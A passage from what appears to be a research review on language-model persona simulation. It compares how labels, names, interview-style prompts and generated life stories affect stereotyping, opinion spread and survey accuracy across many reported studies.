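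In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographics of real survey respondents. Each model either chose one answer or stated a probability for every option. On the General Social Survey, the distribution of single answers differed from the human distribution by 0.056 to 0.090, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). With stated probabilities, the difference was only 0.011 to 0.023. The models can therefore describe a spread of opinion that their single answers don't show. This result is for the whole sample, so the spread within a particular group may still be wrong.

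Raising the temperature made the text incoherent before it removed the flattening. GPT-4's text became incoherent at 1.4 (the default is 1) and Wizard Vicuna's at 1.8.

Temperature is a poor tool for this purpose because it changes the choice of the next word, and an uncommon opinion needs a whole sequence of sensible words. A model gives each possible next word a score z and a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one word has a probability of 90% at T = 1 and its only alternative has 10%, raising T to 1.4 increases the alternative to 17%. A word that started at one in a thousand gains proportionally far more, about sevenfold before rescaling. A model's vocabulary contains thousands of such words, and most of them make no sense in a given sentence.

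Flattening persists in some newer models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Within a political party, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 41% to 91% of the human value, depending on the model and survey. The standard deviations of two separate samples of real people differed by at most 4%.

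### Does identity explain the answer?

One can test part of Wang and colleagues' objection to identity prompts by measuring whether identity affects models' answers more than it affects people's. In their data, the models' answers differed more between identities than people's answers did, and more than the outsiders' imitations did.

Chen and colleagues measured the same thing on survey questions with η² (eta squared), the variation between groups divided by the total variation. It is 0 if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the answer and 1 if the group determines it. In the General Social Survey, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the simulations. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in a model. Reducing variation within groups raises η² even if the groups'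 averages are right. But the averages were also off, and the models exaggerated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested whether such differences come from the label or from other information about the person. Each prompt contained eight of a respondent's earlier survey answers and a demographic profile. In one condition, the profile came from another respondent chosen at random. The researchers then measured what share of the real differences between groups appeared in the models' predictions. On a Pew survey, the median share across 11 open-weight models was 36% with predictions grouped by the profile in the prompt, and 12% with predictions grouped by the respondents' true attributes.

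For example, respondents earning $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. With swapped profiles, the predictions differed by 51 points between the two income labels, but by 2 points between people who really had those incomes. A statistical model fitted to human answers also followed the label, but it made more use of the respondent's other answers and reproduced 27% of the differences by true attributes.

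Chen and colleagues found exaggerated gaps between groups, whereas Wang, Shan and Ku found that simulated gaps were typically a fifth of their real size, even with the correct profile. The two studies used different models and questions, and Wang, Shan and Ku also supplied earlier answers. Researchers therefore can't correct for a label's influence by shrinking all group differences by a fixed amount.

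Researchers sometimes mention identity only to get a wider range of responses, and Wang and colleagues tested whether identity is necessary for that. Their prompts asked for a comment on a friend's plan to move to another planet, possible harms of an app that rents out personalities, and views on chatbots in therapy. Some prompts gave the persona a race, gender, age or disability. Others gave it a Myers-Briggs personality type, an astrological sign, a political leaning or a short invented profile ("i have a cat named george"). Each kind of prompt produced 99 answers, 33 for each of three personas.

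All four models reached their widest range of answers without a sensitive demographic attribute. The invented profiles gave the most variety on three of the four models, and astrological signs and personality types did well on Wizard Vicuna. Prompts without any persona tended to give the least variety. Part of the profiles' lead is superficial, since the models often repeated details from the profile, and an answer could look different just because it mentioned a cat. The researchers also didn't compare the answers with human ones here. The success of astrological signs shows that variety isn't evidence of realism, but variety may be enough for someone brainstorming about an app's possible harms.

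Identity prompts also changed answers in ways that were not useful for the task. When prompted to answer as a Black woman, GPT-4 began comments with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey", and when prompted to answer as a white man, it began them with "Hey buddy".

### Tests on newer models

Several later studies bear on the prediction that newer models will have the same problems, though each covers only part of the original design.

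For disability, the closest comparison is by Bombieri and colleagues, who had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write 1,080 social media posts as people with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression, and compared them with real posts from Reddit. At least 96% of each model's posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when it was writing as a person with depression. Distinctive words in the models' posts included "grateful", "journey" and "community", compared with "job", "pain" and "doctor" in the real posts.

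People may go to such forums when they need help, so the real posts probably overstate how unhappy disabled people are in general. Scoring posts by counting emotional words also misses context. But the gap is too large for these two problems to explain it convincingly on their own. The study includes no posts by outsiders imitating disabled people, so it shows that the models differ from this sample of disabled people but not that they resemble anyone else. The three models are newer than those of 2023 but well behind current ones.

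Portrayals of non-binary people seem to exaggerate hardship rather than cheerfulness. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants described ChatGPT's responses to prompts about non-binary people as condescending and stereotypical. One objected that the responses reduced a person's identity to a struggle over gender. Both kinds of exaggeration would fit a model that repeats the most familiar story about a group.

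A related test had models rate groups instead of speaking for them. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared ratings from 193 people and five open models on 50 combinations of identities. The models rated marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. How well they matched human ratings also varied by group, and every model fell below the study's threshold for comparable accuracy across groups on disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status. This supports the concern that errors fall unevenly, but does not show whether a persona would sound like a member of the group or an outsider.

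In survey simulations, which include more recent models, the results depend on what researchers ask for. Wang, Shan and Ku found that larger models reproduced more of the real group differences, but the best, including commercial models such as GPT-6.1 Terra, reached only about 60% on the Pew survey, compared with 82% for the statistical model. Attitudes were harder to reproduce than circumstances such as savings and debts. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in 7 of the 11 open-weight models, simulated atheists said so more often.

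In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas running on GPT-6-sol reversed 45 differences between demographic groups and matched 41. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much better results for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Across 382 differences in opinion surveys, the two models got the direction right about 79% to 83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%. The Claude results may be better partly because those models answered in percentages, while the GPT-6-sol personas chose between options, but the surveys and models also differed.

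Newer models still don't predict individuals well from labels. Chen and colleagues compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, every model was at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than the smallest Llama model on both surveys but exaggerated the influence of demographics more.

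## Experiments that vary the wording of a demographic prompt

A researcher who knows only a persona's race and gender can still word the prompt in many ways. When Wang and colleagues replaced labels with names, they also changed the instruction, so their test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Lutz and colleagues varied the instruction separately from the way the prompt conveyed identity.

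The researchers first read 47 papers in which models simulate personas. Thirty told the model to be someone, 14 asked it about a third person, and only 4 used an interview-style format. To signal identity, 26 papers used a plain label such as "a Hispanic woman", 12 gave a category and a value, as on a form, and 4 used a name. Some papers used several kinds of prompt, so they are counted more than once. The experiment tests every combination of the three formats and the three ways of signaling identity.

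### Nine prompts for the same person

For Marisol Hernandez, the invented bus driver from Pueblo, the nine prompts look like this. The last row describes the interview-style prompts in words.

| Format | Plain label | Category and value | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | You are a Hispanic woman. | You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'. | You are a person named Ms. Hernandez. |
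| Third person | Think of a Hispanic woman. | Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'. | Think of a person named Ms. Hernandez. |
| Interview-style | She has told an interviewer that she is a woman and that she is Hispanic. | She has given her gender as 'female' and her race/ethnicity as 'Hispanic'. | She has given her name as Ms. Hernandez. |

An interview-style prompt tells the model it is being interviewed, shows it these questions and answers, and ends with the question the researchers want answered.

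Lutz and colleagues used 15 groups, combining five races or ethnicities (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern) with three genders (men, women and non-binary people). The name condition used ten surnames for each race or ethnicity and signaled gender with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 of each for every group and prompt. They also answered 100 Pew survey questions for eight of the groups, since the survey data didn't cover Middle Eastern or non-binary respondents. The researchers compared the probability that the model gave to each answer option with the answers of real people in the group.

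The five models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, OLMo-2-32B and OLMo-2-7B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. All five are open models, now well behind the current ones. Each prompt came in two phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as", to check whether the results depended on the exact wording. The phrasing sometimes mattered, but on every measure it had less effect than names or the interview-style format.

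### Less stereotyped text

Names and the interview-style format both reduced the number of marked words, the words that distinguish a group's texts from those of white or male personas. They also made the counts more equal across groups. The table shows the estimated change from using a name instead of a plain label, and from using the interview-style format instead of a direct instruction. The "gap" is the standard deviation of the counts across groups.

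| Model | Marked words, name | Marked words, interview-style | Gap, name | Gap, interview-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | −11.4 | −10.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | −7.3 | −4.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −2.6 |

All of these changes are statistically significant. For Llama-3.3-70B's self-descriptions, the estimated gap is 14.3 words with a direct instruction and a plain label, and a name reduces it to 8.4. Writing the label as a category and a value also reduced marked words for every model, but by less than a name did. Asking about a third person made little difference.

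The words that became rarer include clichés. Across all prompts, the marked words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", those for Hispanic women included "vibrant" and "heritage", and those for Middle Eastern men included "faith" and "hospitality". Lutz and colleagues counted how many self-descriptions used words about resilience for Black personas, heritage or culture for non-white personas, religion for Middle Eastern personas, and gender identity for non-binary personas. Names and the interview-style format lowered all four shares on all five models.

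Part of the improvement with the interview format may be an artifact on two models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. In this format, models more often refused to answer or described themselves as an AI. The researchers removed these responses, and with fewer texts left, fewer words can reach statistical significance. Gemma-3-27B gave such responses up to 100% of the time for some combinations of prompt and group, especially for non-binary personas. The other three models did so at most 2.4% of the time, so lost texts can't explain their improvement.

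Names also increased the variety of the texts within each group on all five models. Mixing ten surnames in each group could have caused this, but the researchers got very similar results when they measured variety separately for each surname. The interview-style format increased variety on three models and had no clear effect on Llama-3.3-70B or Gemma-3-27B.

### Answers in Spanish to questions in English

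Every prompt was in English, but models often described Hispanic personas in another language. The table shows the percentage of non-English self-descriptions for Hispanic personas with a plain label.

| Format | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13.3 | 8.3 | 36.5 | 72.2 | 31.0 |
| Third person | 74.2 | 2.8 | 69.5 | 98.8 | 3.8 |
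| Interview-style | 0 | 12.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt gave a name, the rate of language switching was never above 0.2%. When it gave a category and a value, the rate reached 22.8% on Gemma-3-27B but was 0 on Llama-3.3-70B. The interview-style format eliminated switching on four models but not on Llama-3.1-8B, where it was slightly more common than with a direct instruction. Personas from other groups rarely switched language.

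Lutz and colleagues interpret the switching as reflecting the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats members of an ethnic group as outsiders however long they have lived in a country. Some Hispanic Americans would use Spanish in a bio, but the study has no human texts to show how many. The percentages are also approximate for texts that mix languages, because the software assigned each text a single language. Even so, a rate of 98.8% in reply to an English question is implausibly high for Hispanic Americans, and the same model's rate fell to zero when the format changed.

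### Opinions didn't improve with names

On the survey questions, OLMo-2-7B came closest to the human answers. With plain labels, its average Wasserstein distance from them was about 0.14 in the direct and third-person formats, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview-style format reduced the distance to about 0.12, both with plain labels and with labels written as a category and a value. With names, the distance stayed near 0.14 in every format.

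The interview-style format significantly reduced the distance on four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.019. Names reduced it by 0.010 on OLMo-2-32B, increased it by 0.005 on Llama-3.1-8B and had no significant effect on the other three. Names therefore made the text less stereotyped but did not consistently make the opinions more accurate. For a survey simulation, these results favor a label in the interview-style format, although the gain is small. For OLMo-2-7B, the distance varied more between groups than between formats, averaging 0.12 for Black personas and 0.15 to 0.16 for white ones.

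Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did no better than random answers with most prompts, and often worse. Their texts also contained the most marked words and varied the least. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave one answer option a probability above 99.9%, whereas real groups are rarely that unanimous. This was often the option that most people in the group had chosen, so the model's answers carried some information about the majority view but didn't reproduce the disagreement within the group.

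This doesn't establish that larger models are worse at simulation. Five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training, and the result depends on how researchers obtain the distribution. Chen and colleagues found that models describe the spread of opinion much better when asked to state a probability for every option. Lutz and colleagues also kept the answer options in a fixed order, and the order can influence a model's choice.

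A label can also make a model's judgments less accurate than no label. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. Without demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding labels moved the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness.

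In one example, two of four women rated a comment "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale, and one chose "very offensive". When the prompt described the annotator as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Four people are a small sample, but the example shows how a label can lead a model to strongly favor one answer when members of the group disagree.

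### Does a name only weaken the signal?

A name might reduce stereotyping because it leads the model to portray members of the group more realistically, or because the model fails to connect the name with the group. In the second case, text meant to portray Hispanic women would contain fewer stereotypes about them because it would be less about them.

*Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors* (Giorgi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers created 641 personas for GPT-4o, to match the number of participants in an earlier study of how people judge offensive posts. That study found that women, Black people and liberals considered more posts offensive. Some prompts stated one attribute, such as "You are female", and others gave only a name, such as "Your name is Ethel". Each persona then judged five posts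 that were hostile to Black people.

The researchers measured differences between groups with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With labels, Black personas flagged more posts than white ones (d = 2.15), and women flagged more than men (d = 0.87). With names, the gender difference shrank to 0.28 and the race difference was no longer significant. Labels produced the known differences, but probably exaggerated them. The difference between conservative and liberal personas was 4.58 standard deviations, which leaves almost no overlap between them.

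Giorgi and colleagues also compared the vocabulary that labels and names produced on five political and social topics. For each word or short phrase, they calculated how strongly its use was related to the persona's race, gender or age, once under labels and once under names. The two sets of values correlated weakly, averaging 0.12 for both race and gender and about zero for age, which suggests that labels and names evoked different portrayals.

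A low correlation alone doesn't show that names have no effect. Names could evoke a different portrayal from labels, which would lower the correlation. So would small differences between groups, because the values would be noisy. The offensiveness ratings are more direct evidence, but both results come from a single model.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how strongly different cues signal a user's race to a model. They added a note about the user to requests for advice, then asked three models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. When the note stated that the user was Black, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in more than 99% of cases, and OLMo-2-7B did so in 65%. When the note instead gave a first name typical of Black Americans, Llama-3.1-8B answered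 "Black" in 5% to 11% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names. OLMo-2-7B almost always answered "white" to these names.

Lutz and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison isn't exact, because one study used first names for a user and the other used surnames for a persona. A model may also be reluctant to guess a race that still affects its answers. Still, if OLMo-2-7B rarely infers from a name that a person is Black, its lack of stereotypes about Black people in the name condition isn't surprising.

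Wang and colleagues found that names often brought models' answers closer to what Black Americans wrote about themselves. This seems to favor the first explanation, but it is also compatible with the second. If a label makes the model exaggerate hardship, a name that the model barely connects with the group could produce a more ordinary answer, closer to the members' own accounts.

The experiment by Lutz and colleagues has no prompt that mentions only "a person", which would help decide between the explanations. If a model's answers for Ms. Hernandez matched its answers for an unspecified person, the name would only have weakened the signal. If they differed in the same direction as the answers of real Hispanic women, the name would have conveyed something useful. The interview-style format is less open to this objection because it improved portrayals even though the persona states her race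 and gender outright.

### What else a name conveys

Names distinctive of a group don't represent the whole group. The ten surnames that Lutz and colleagues used for Black personas are Smalls, Jeanbaptiste, Diallo, Kamara, Pierrelouis, Gadson, Jeanlouis, Bah, Desir and Mensah. Most are Haitian or West African. Many Black Americans share surnames such as Williams or Johnson with many white Americans, so a search for distinctive names favors families that immigrated more recently. That may be why one model placed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", an American persona with a French name, in Paris.

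*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems with using names to represent race and gender. Much of its evidence concerns software that guesses a real person's identity from their name. One evaluation compared such guesses with what nearly 20,000 social science authors reported about themselves. The software misclassified 55% to 75% of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but less than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean.

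A persona prompt reverses this task, because the researcher starts with an identity and chooses a name to convey it. The unequal error rates still matter because some groups have few names that clearly indicate membership. For those groups, researchers have to choose between ambiguous names and names that few members have.

Gender is also hard to convey through names. Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany. A gender-neutral name doesn't identify a non-binary person, and in one survey only half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had chosen a neutral one. A system that infers gender from first names will therefore often misgender transgender people and leave out non-binary people. Lutz and colleagues avoided first names for this reason. But the title "Mx." indicates a non-binary identity almost as openly as a label does, so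 their name condition differs less from a label for non-binary personas than for the others.

A name can suggest age and class too. "Ethel" suggests an older woman, and Germans associate "Kevin" with a lower social class. If answers change when a researcher replaces "Ethel" with "Jermaine Washington", the cause could be race, gender, age or class. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing names that suggest a similar age and class, but they need evidence about how people and models perceive those names. That evidence applies only to a particular time and place, and many studies rely on US census records or lists of baby names.

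Gautam and colleagues also consider it ethically acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, and marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about bias from imaginary people with typical names. They reject inferring real people's identities from their names, even for a useful purpose. A researcher who turns a real participant into a persona should therefore ask the participant about race and gender instead of guessing from the name.

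### When the prompt describes the user

Two studies from January 2026 tested cues about the user a model is advising. The model answers as an assistant rather than adopting a persona. These studies are useful here because they compare more kinds of cue than the persona experiments do, on a much larger scale.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six cues for a user's gender, race or age. Four were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions). The other two were earlier chatbot conversations, written either by a real member of the group or by a language model imitating one. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, answered 1,666 questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, whether a medical claim was true, or who was at fault in a personal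 conflict. The study covered ten user groups, with five versions of each cue and three answers per prompt. Including a condition without any cue, it collected about 10.5 million responses.

Across all questions, the correlations between cues were between 0.91 and 0.96. A correlation across questions can be high even if the cues lead to different treatment of men and women, so these figures don't show that the cues are interchangeable.

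Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between user groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only 1 of the 24, whereas an explicit statement of the attribute in the user's message did so in 20. For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to take the attribute into account.

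Conversations with real people, the most natural of the six cues, produced significant differences in 9 combinations. At least one other cue produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9. In 12 of the 15 combinations where real conversations showed no difference, at least one other cue did. A test with explicit statements can therefore find differences that wouldn't occur in ordinary use, and a test with names can miss differences that would occur.

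Tonneau and colleagues studied the effect of a user's race and gender with 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They chose requests for which the right answer didn't depend on either. They compared first names, labels and earlier conversations, and they also rewrote requests in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

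They avoided the problem with correlations by first subtracting the model's answer to the same request without a cue, leaving only the change. Different lists of names for Black users produced almost the same changes, with a correlation of 0.99. Names and labels correlated at 0.84, and earlier conversations correlated with other cues at about 0.7. Dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

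They then compared Black and white users. The changes correlated at 0.98 between races when the cue was the same, but at 0.66 between cues when the race was the same, so the kind of cue mattered more than the race it was supposed to convey.

Changing the cue could even reverse which group a model favored. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and task, at least one cue gave higher outcomes for Black users while another gave higher outcomes for white users, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two results didn't overlap. Gender results reversed in the same number of combinations. A researcher who used a single cue would have found a result in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, since several cues can share a weakness.

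Two mechanisms seem to contribute. The first is the difference in signal strength that makes names hard to interpret. A model's guess about the user's race predicted its advice better than the race the researchers intended to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white, while the intended race had no significant effect.

A cue to a user's identity also changes other features of the prompt. Dialect alters the grammar of a request, and an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and introduces other topics. The reading difficulty of the prompt was related to the model's advice in all nine combinations. OLMo-2-7B never inferred that users who wrote in dialect were Black, but it still gave them noticeably different advice. A difference between cues can therefore look like a response to race when the model is responding to the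 wording.

### What a study with one cue can show

These findings limit what researchers can conclude from a single kind of prompt. If a study uses only names and finds no difference between Black and white personas, the model may treat the groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with race. If a study uses only plain labels and finds a large difference, the difference may disappear when the same information comes in another form, as it did for most of the Spanish self-descriptions. Both teams recommend using several cues, and Tonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting the results for each cue separately, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions.

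When testing an assistant, researchers can give more weight to the cues that occur in real use. People often reveal something about themselves in conversation, but they seldom state their race before asking about overtime pay. A simulated survey respondent has no comparable natural cue, because the researcher writes the whole persona. A result would be more robust if several prompts produced it, but the answers could all reflect the same stereotype, so the researcher still has to compare them with those of real people.

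## Life stories written by a language model

A label or name describes a person in a few words, whereas a generated backstory can run to thousands. To generate one, researchers either give a model a list of demographics to expand into a biography, or ask it an open question, accept whatever life story it writes, and estimate the narrator's demographics afterwards.

According to Li and colleagues, most companies that produce personas on a large scale have a model write free-form descriptions from a short input. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analyzed 83 prompts that researchers used to generate personas. It found that the researchers typically requested demographics, behaviors and attitudes, and often asked for a concise description.

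Moon and colleagues tried both procedures. They gave a model the demographics of a white man over 65 with a postgraduate degree and a household income below $20,000. The model wrote about a retired university teacher who hikes, photographs landscapes and enjoys his grandchildren. The story gives no reason for his low income. One of the freely written stories has a 30-year-old narrator from Clarksville, Tennessee, who was a lonely child, has never had a job and still has no friends.

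These examples differ partly because different kinds of model wrote them. The free stories came from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The expanded ones came from a chat model, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Moon and colleagues used a chat model to expand stories because the text from base models sometimes didn't reflect the demographics they were given.

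### How a stereotype gets into a biography

A model that expands "Hispanic woman, 52, Colorado" into a biography has to add details such as whether she goes to church, how she votes and what she worries about. Suppose that 40% of real women with these demographics attend church every week, but the model writes weekly attendance into 90 of 100 biographies. A second model given these biographies could produce a sample in which 90% attend without adding any bias of its own, so testing only the second model would not reveal the problem.

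A biography can also spread an error to more answers than a label does. With only a label, the model makes a new guess for each survey question, but a fact invented for a biography stays in the prompt and influences the answers about abortion, schools and charity.

For the profile of the data analyst in Manhattan, Li and colleagues took only age, sex, race and state from the census data. The model gave him an income of $185,000, liberal views, a preference for the Democrats and no religion. Each detail is plausible for one person, but if a model gives similar details to most personas of young Asian men, those personas no longer represent the group.

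Free writing avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't mention a group. Stereotypes could still return when the model estimates the narrator's race. It may confidently classify a story about an abuela as Hispanic, but give a less certain estimate for a plausibly Hispanic narrator whose story lacks such clues. Researchers would then select the more stereotypical stories for Hispanic respondents.

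### Generated personas compared with real self-descriptions

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared generated personas with what people wrote about themselves. The researchers recruited 141 people and kept 126 after removing responses that seemed to be copied or written by AI. Participants answered six open questions on topics such as their average day, values and skills. The researchers told them the study was about how people express identity, without mentioning AI.

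GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of a counterpart to each participant. Each prompt gave one of four sets of details: race alone; race and age; race, age and gender; or a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas (126 people × 3 models × 4 prompts) and 9,072 texts.

The researchers looked for marked words by comparing each group's texts with those for white people, separately for models and humans. The table shows some of the words they found.

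| Group | Generated personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, business, festival, morals |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, patient, anime |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, God, design |

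In the generated personas, race is the main fact about a person, even when the prompt also gives an occupation and a relationship status. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic othering, in which minority identities become highly visible but the stories about them lack substance. Human writers of every race, by contrast, mostly wrote about work, family and daily life.

Part of the difference comes from the task. The prompts specified a race, while the participants were just asked about themselves. Words such as "Hispanic" and "old" in the generated texts may therefore just repeat the prompt, though that doesn't explain "abuela" or "kimchi". The human lists are also less reliable because each of these groups had only 21 to 28 participants. Real self-descriptions can contain familiar associations too, such as "math" and "anime".

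The generated texts were more cheerful than the participants' own. On a scale from −1 to 1, a sentiment classifier gave the Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. The researchers argue that praise for resilience or cultural pride makes a stereotype harder to notice, because nothing in the text is insulting.

The measure of variety was the average distance between the embeddings of texts from the same group. When the prompt gave only a race, white personas scored 1.68, Black personas 1.39, Hispanic personas 1.19, and Asian and American Indian personas about 1.1. The human groups scored between 1.86 and 1.97. The full profile closed only about a third of the overall gap between models and people. The paper's formula is an average cosine distance, which can't be much above 1 over many texts, so the published scores must use a different scale and only comparisons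 between them are informative.

Differences in answer length may exaggerate the gap in variety between models and people. The instructions asked for at least 500 words per answer, or 3,000 in total, but few people could write that much in the 30 minutes the survey took. If the human answers were short and each covered one or two topics, they would tend to look more different from one another. Length wouldn't explain why the models wrote more varied texts for white personas than for everyone else.

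### Invented details and simulated elections

Li and colleagues tested how the details in a persona affect simulated opinions. They sampled 1,000 sets of demographics for each US state and had models add more and more detail, from measurable facts to free descriptions. Six open models generated about a million personas in total. The researchers then asked models to vote and answer opinion questions as these people.

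In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast the votes. Personas with only census demographics gave the results closest to the real ones. As the model added details, the simulated voters moved to the left, and with free-form descriptions the Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared in simulations of 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Yi-34B-Chat was an exception and leaned to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

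The drift extended beyond politics. Personas with more invented content more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, considered the humanities more valuable than science and engineering, and chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the results show a shift but can't show whether it was an error. On 500 Pew questions with known answers, how closely the personas matched real opinion also depended on how much the model had invented, more so on some topics than on others.

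Li and colleagues connect the drift to the tone of the personas, which became more positive and subjective as models added detail. The descriptions often contained words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", but hardly mentioned hardship. The drift may also have a more direct cause, because political affiliation is one of the details that the models add. If they make too many personas Democrats, the votes will skew Democratic too.

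### Matching free stories to survey respondents

Moon and colleagues' method, Anthology, tries to obtain varied life stories first and a representative sample second. It has four steps.

1. A base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, answers an open prompt that asks about the narrator's age, childhood, important events and interests. The wording is deliberately simple, because academic language leads to more highly educated narrators.
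2. GPT-4o searches each story for a stated age, income or education. For anything missing, and always for race, gender and political party, a Llama 3 model reads the story and answers the demographic question 40 times. If it answers "female" 36 times, the story gets a 90% probability of having a female narrator.
3. An algorithm matches the stories to the real respondents of a survey.
4. The model reads the matched story and answers the survey questions one after another, with its earlier answers still in the prompt.

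The matching in step 3 uses a weight for every pair of a respondent and a story. The weight is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

weight = P(gender) × P(race) × P(age) × P(education) × P(income)

Suppose Marisol Hernandez had taken the survey. One story's probabilities for her traits are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to a weight of 0.086. Another story fits her gender and age slightly better but has only a 20% probability of a Hispanic narrator. Its probabilities of 0.95, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.043. Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest weight, even if someone else has it, so of these two Hernandez would get the first. The alternative uses each story only once and maximizes the sum of the weights.

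After matching, the researchers add the respondent's real demographics to the end of the story. The experiment therefore compares a story plus a label with a label alone. The added demographics can also fit the story awkwardly. One narrator, a regional manager for three library branches in Texas, gets the matched respondent's high school education and income of at least $100,000.

The researchers simulated three Pew surveys, on food and medicine, politics, and artificial intelligence, with about 2,500 respondents and six to eight questions each. The political survey includes the question about the decline of organized religion. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so lower is better. The last row compares random halves of the human sample with each other.

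| Persona | Llama-3-70B: food | Llama: politics | Llama: AI | Mixtral-8x22B: food | Mixtral: politics | Mixtral: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics as sentences | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Demographics as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Biography expanded from demographics | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
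| Free story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

On Llama, free stories did better than both label prompts in every survey, but only 3% to 10% better than the stronger one. On Mixtral, they beat both only in the food survey. Expanded biographies did best on Mixtral in two surveys and worst on Llama in the political one. All the simulations were much further from the human answers than two halves of the human sample were from each other.

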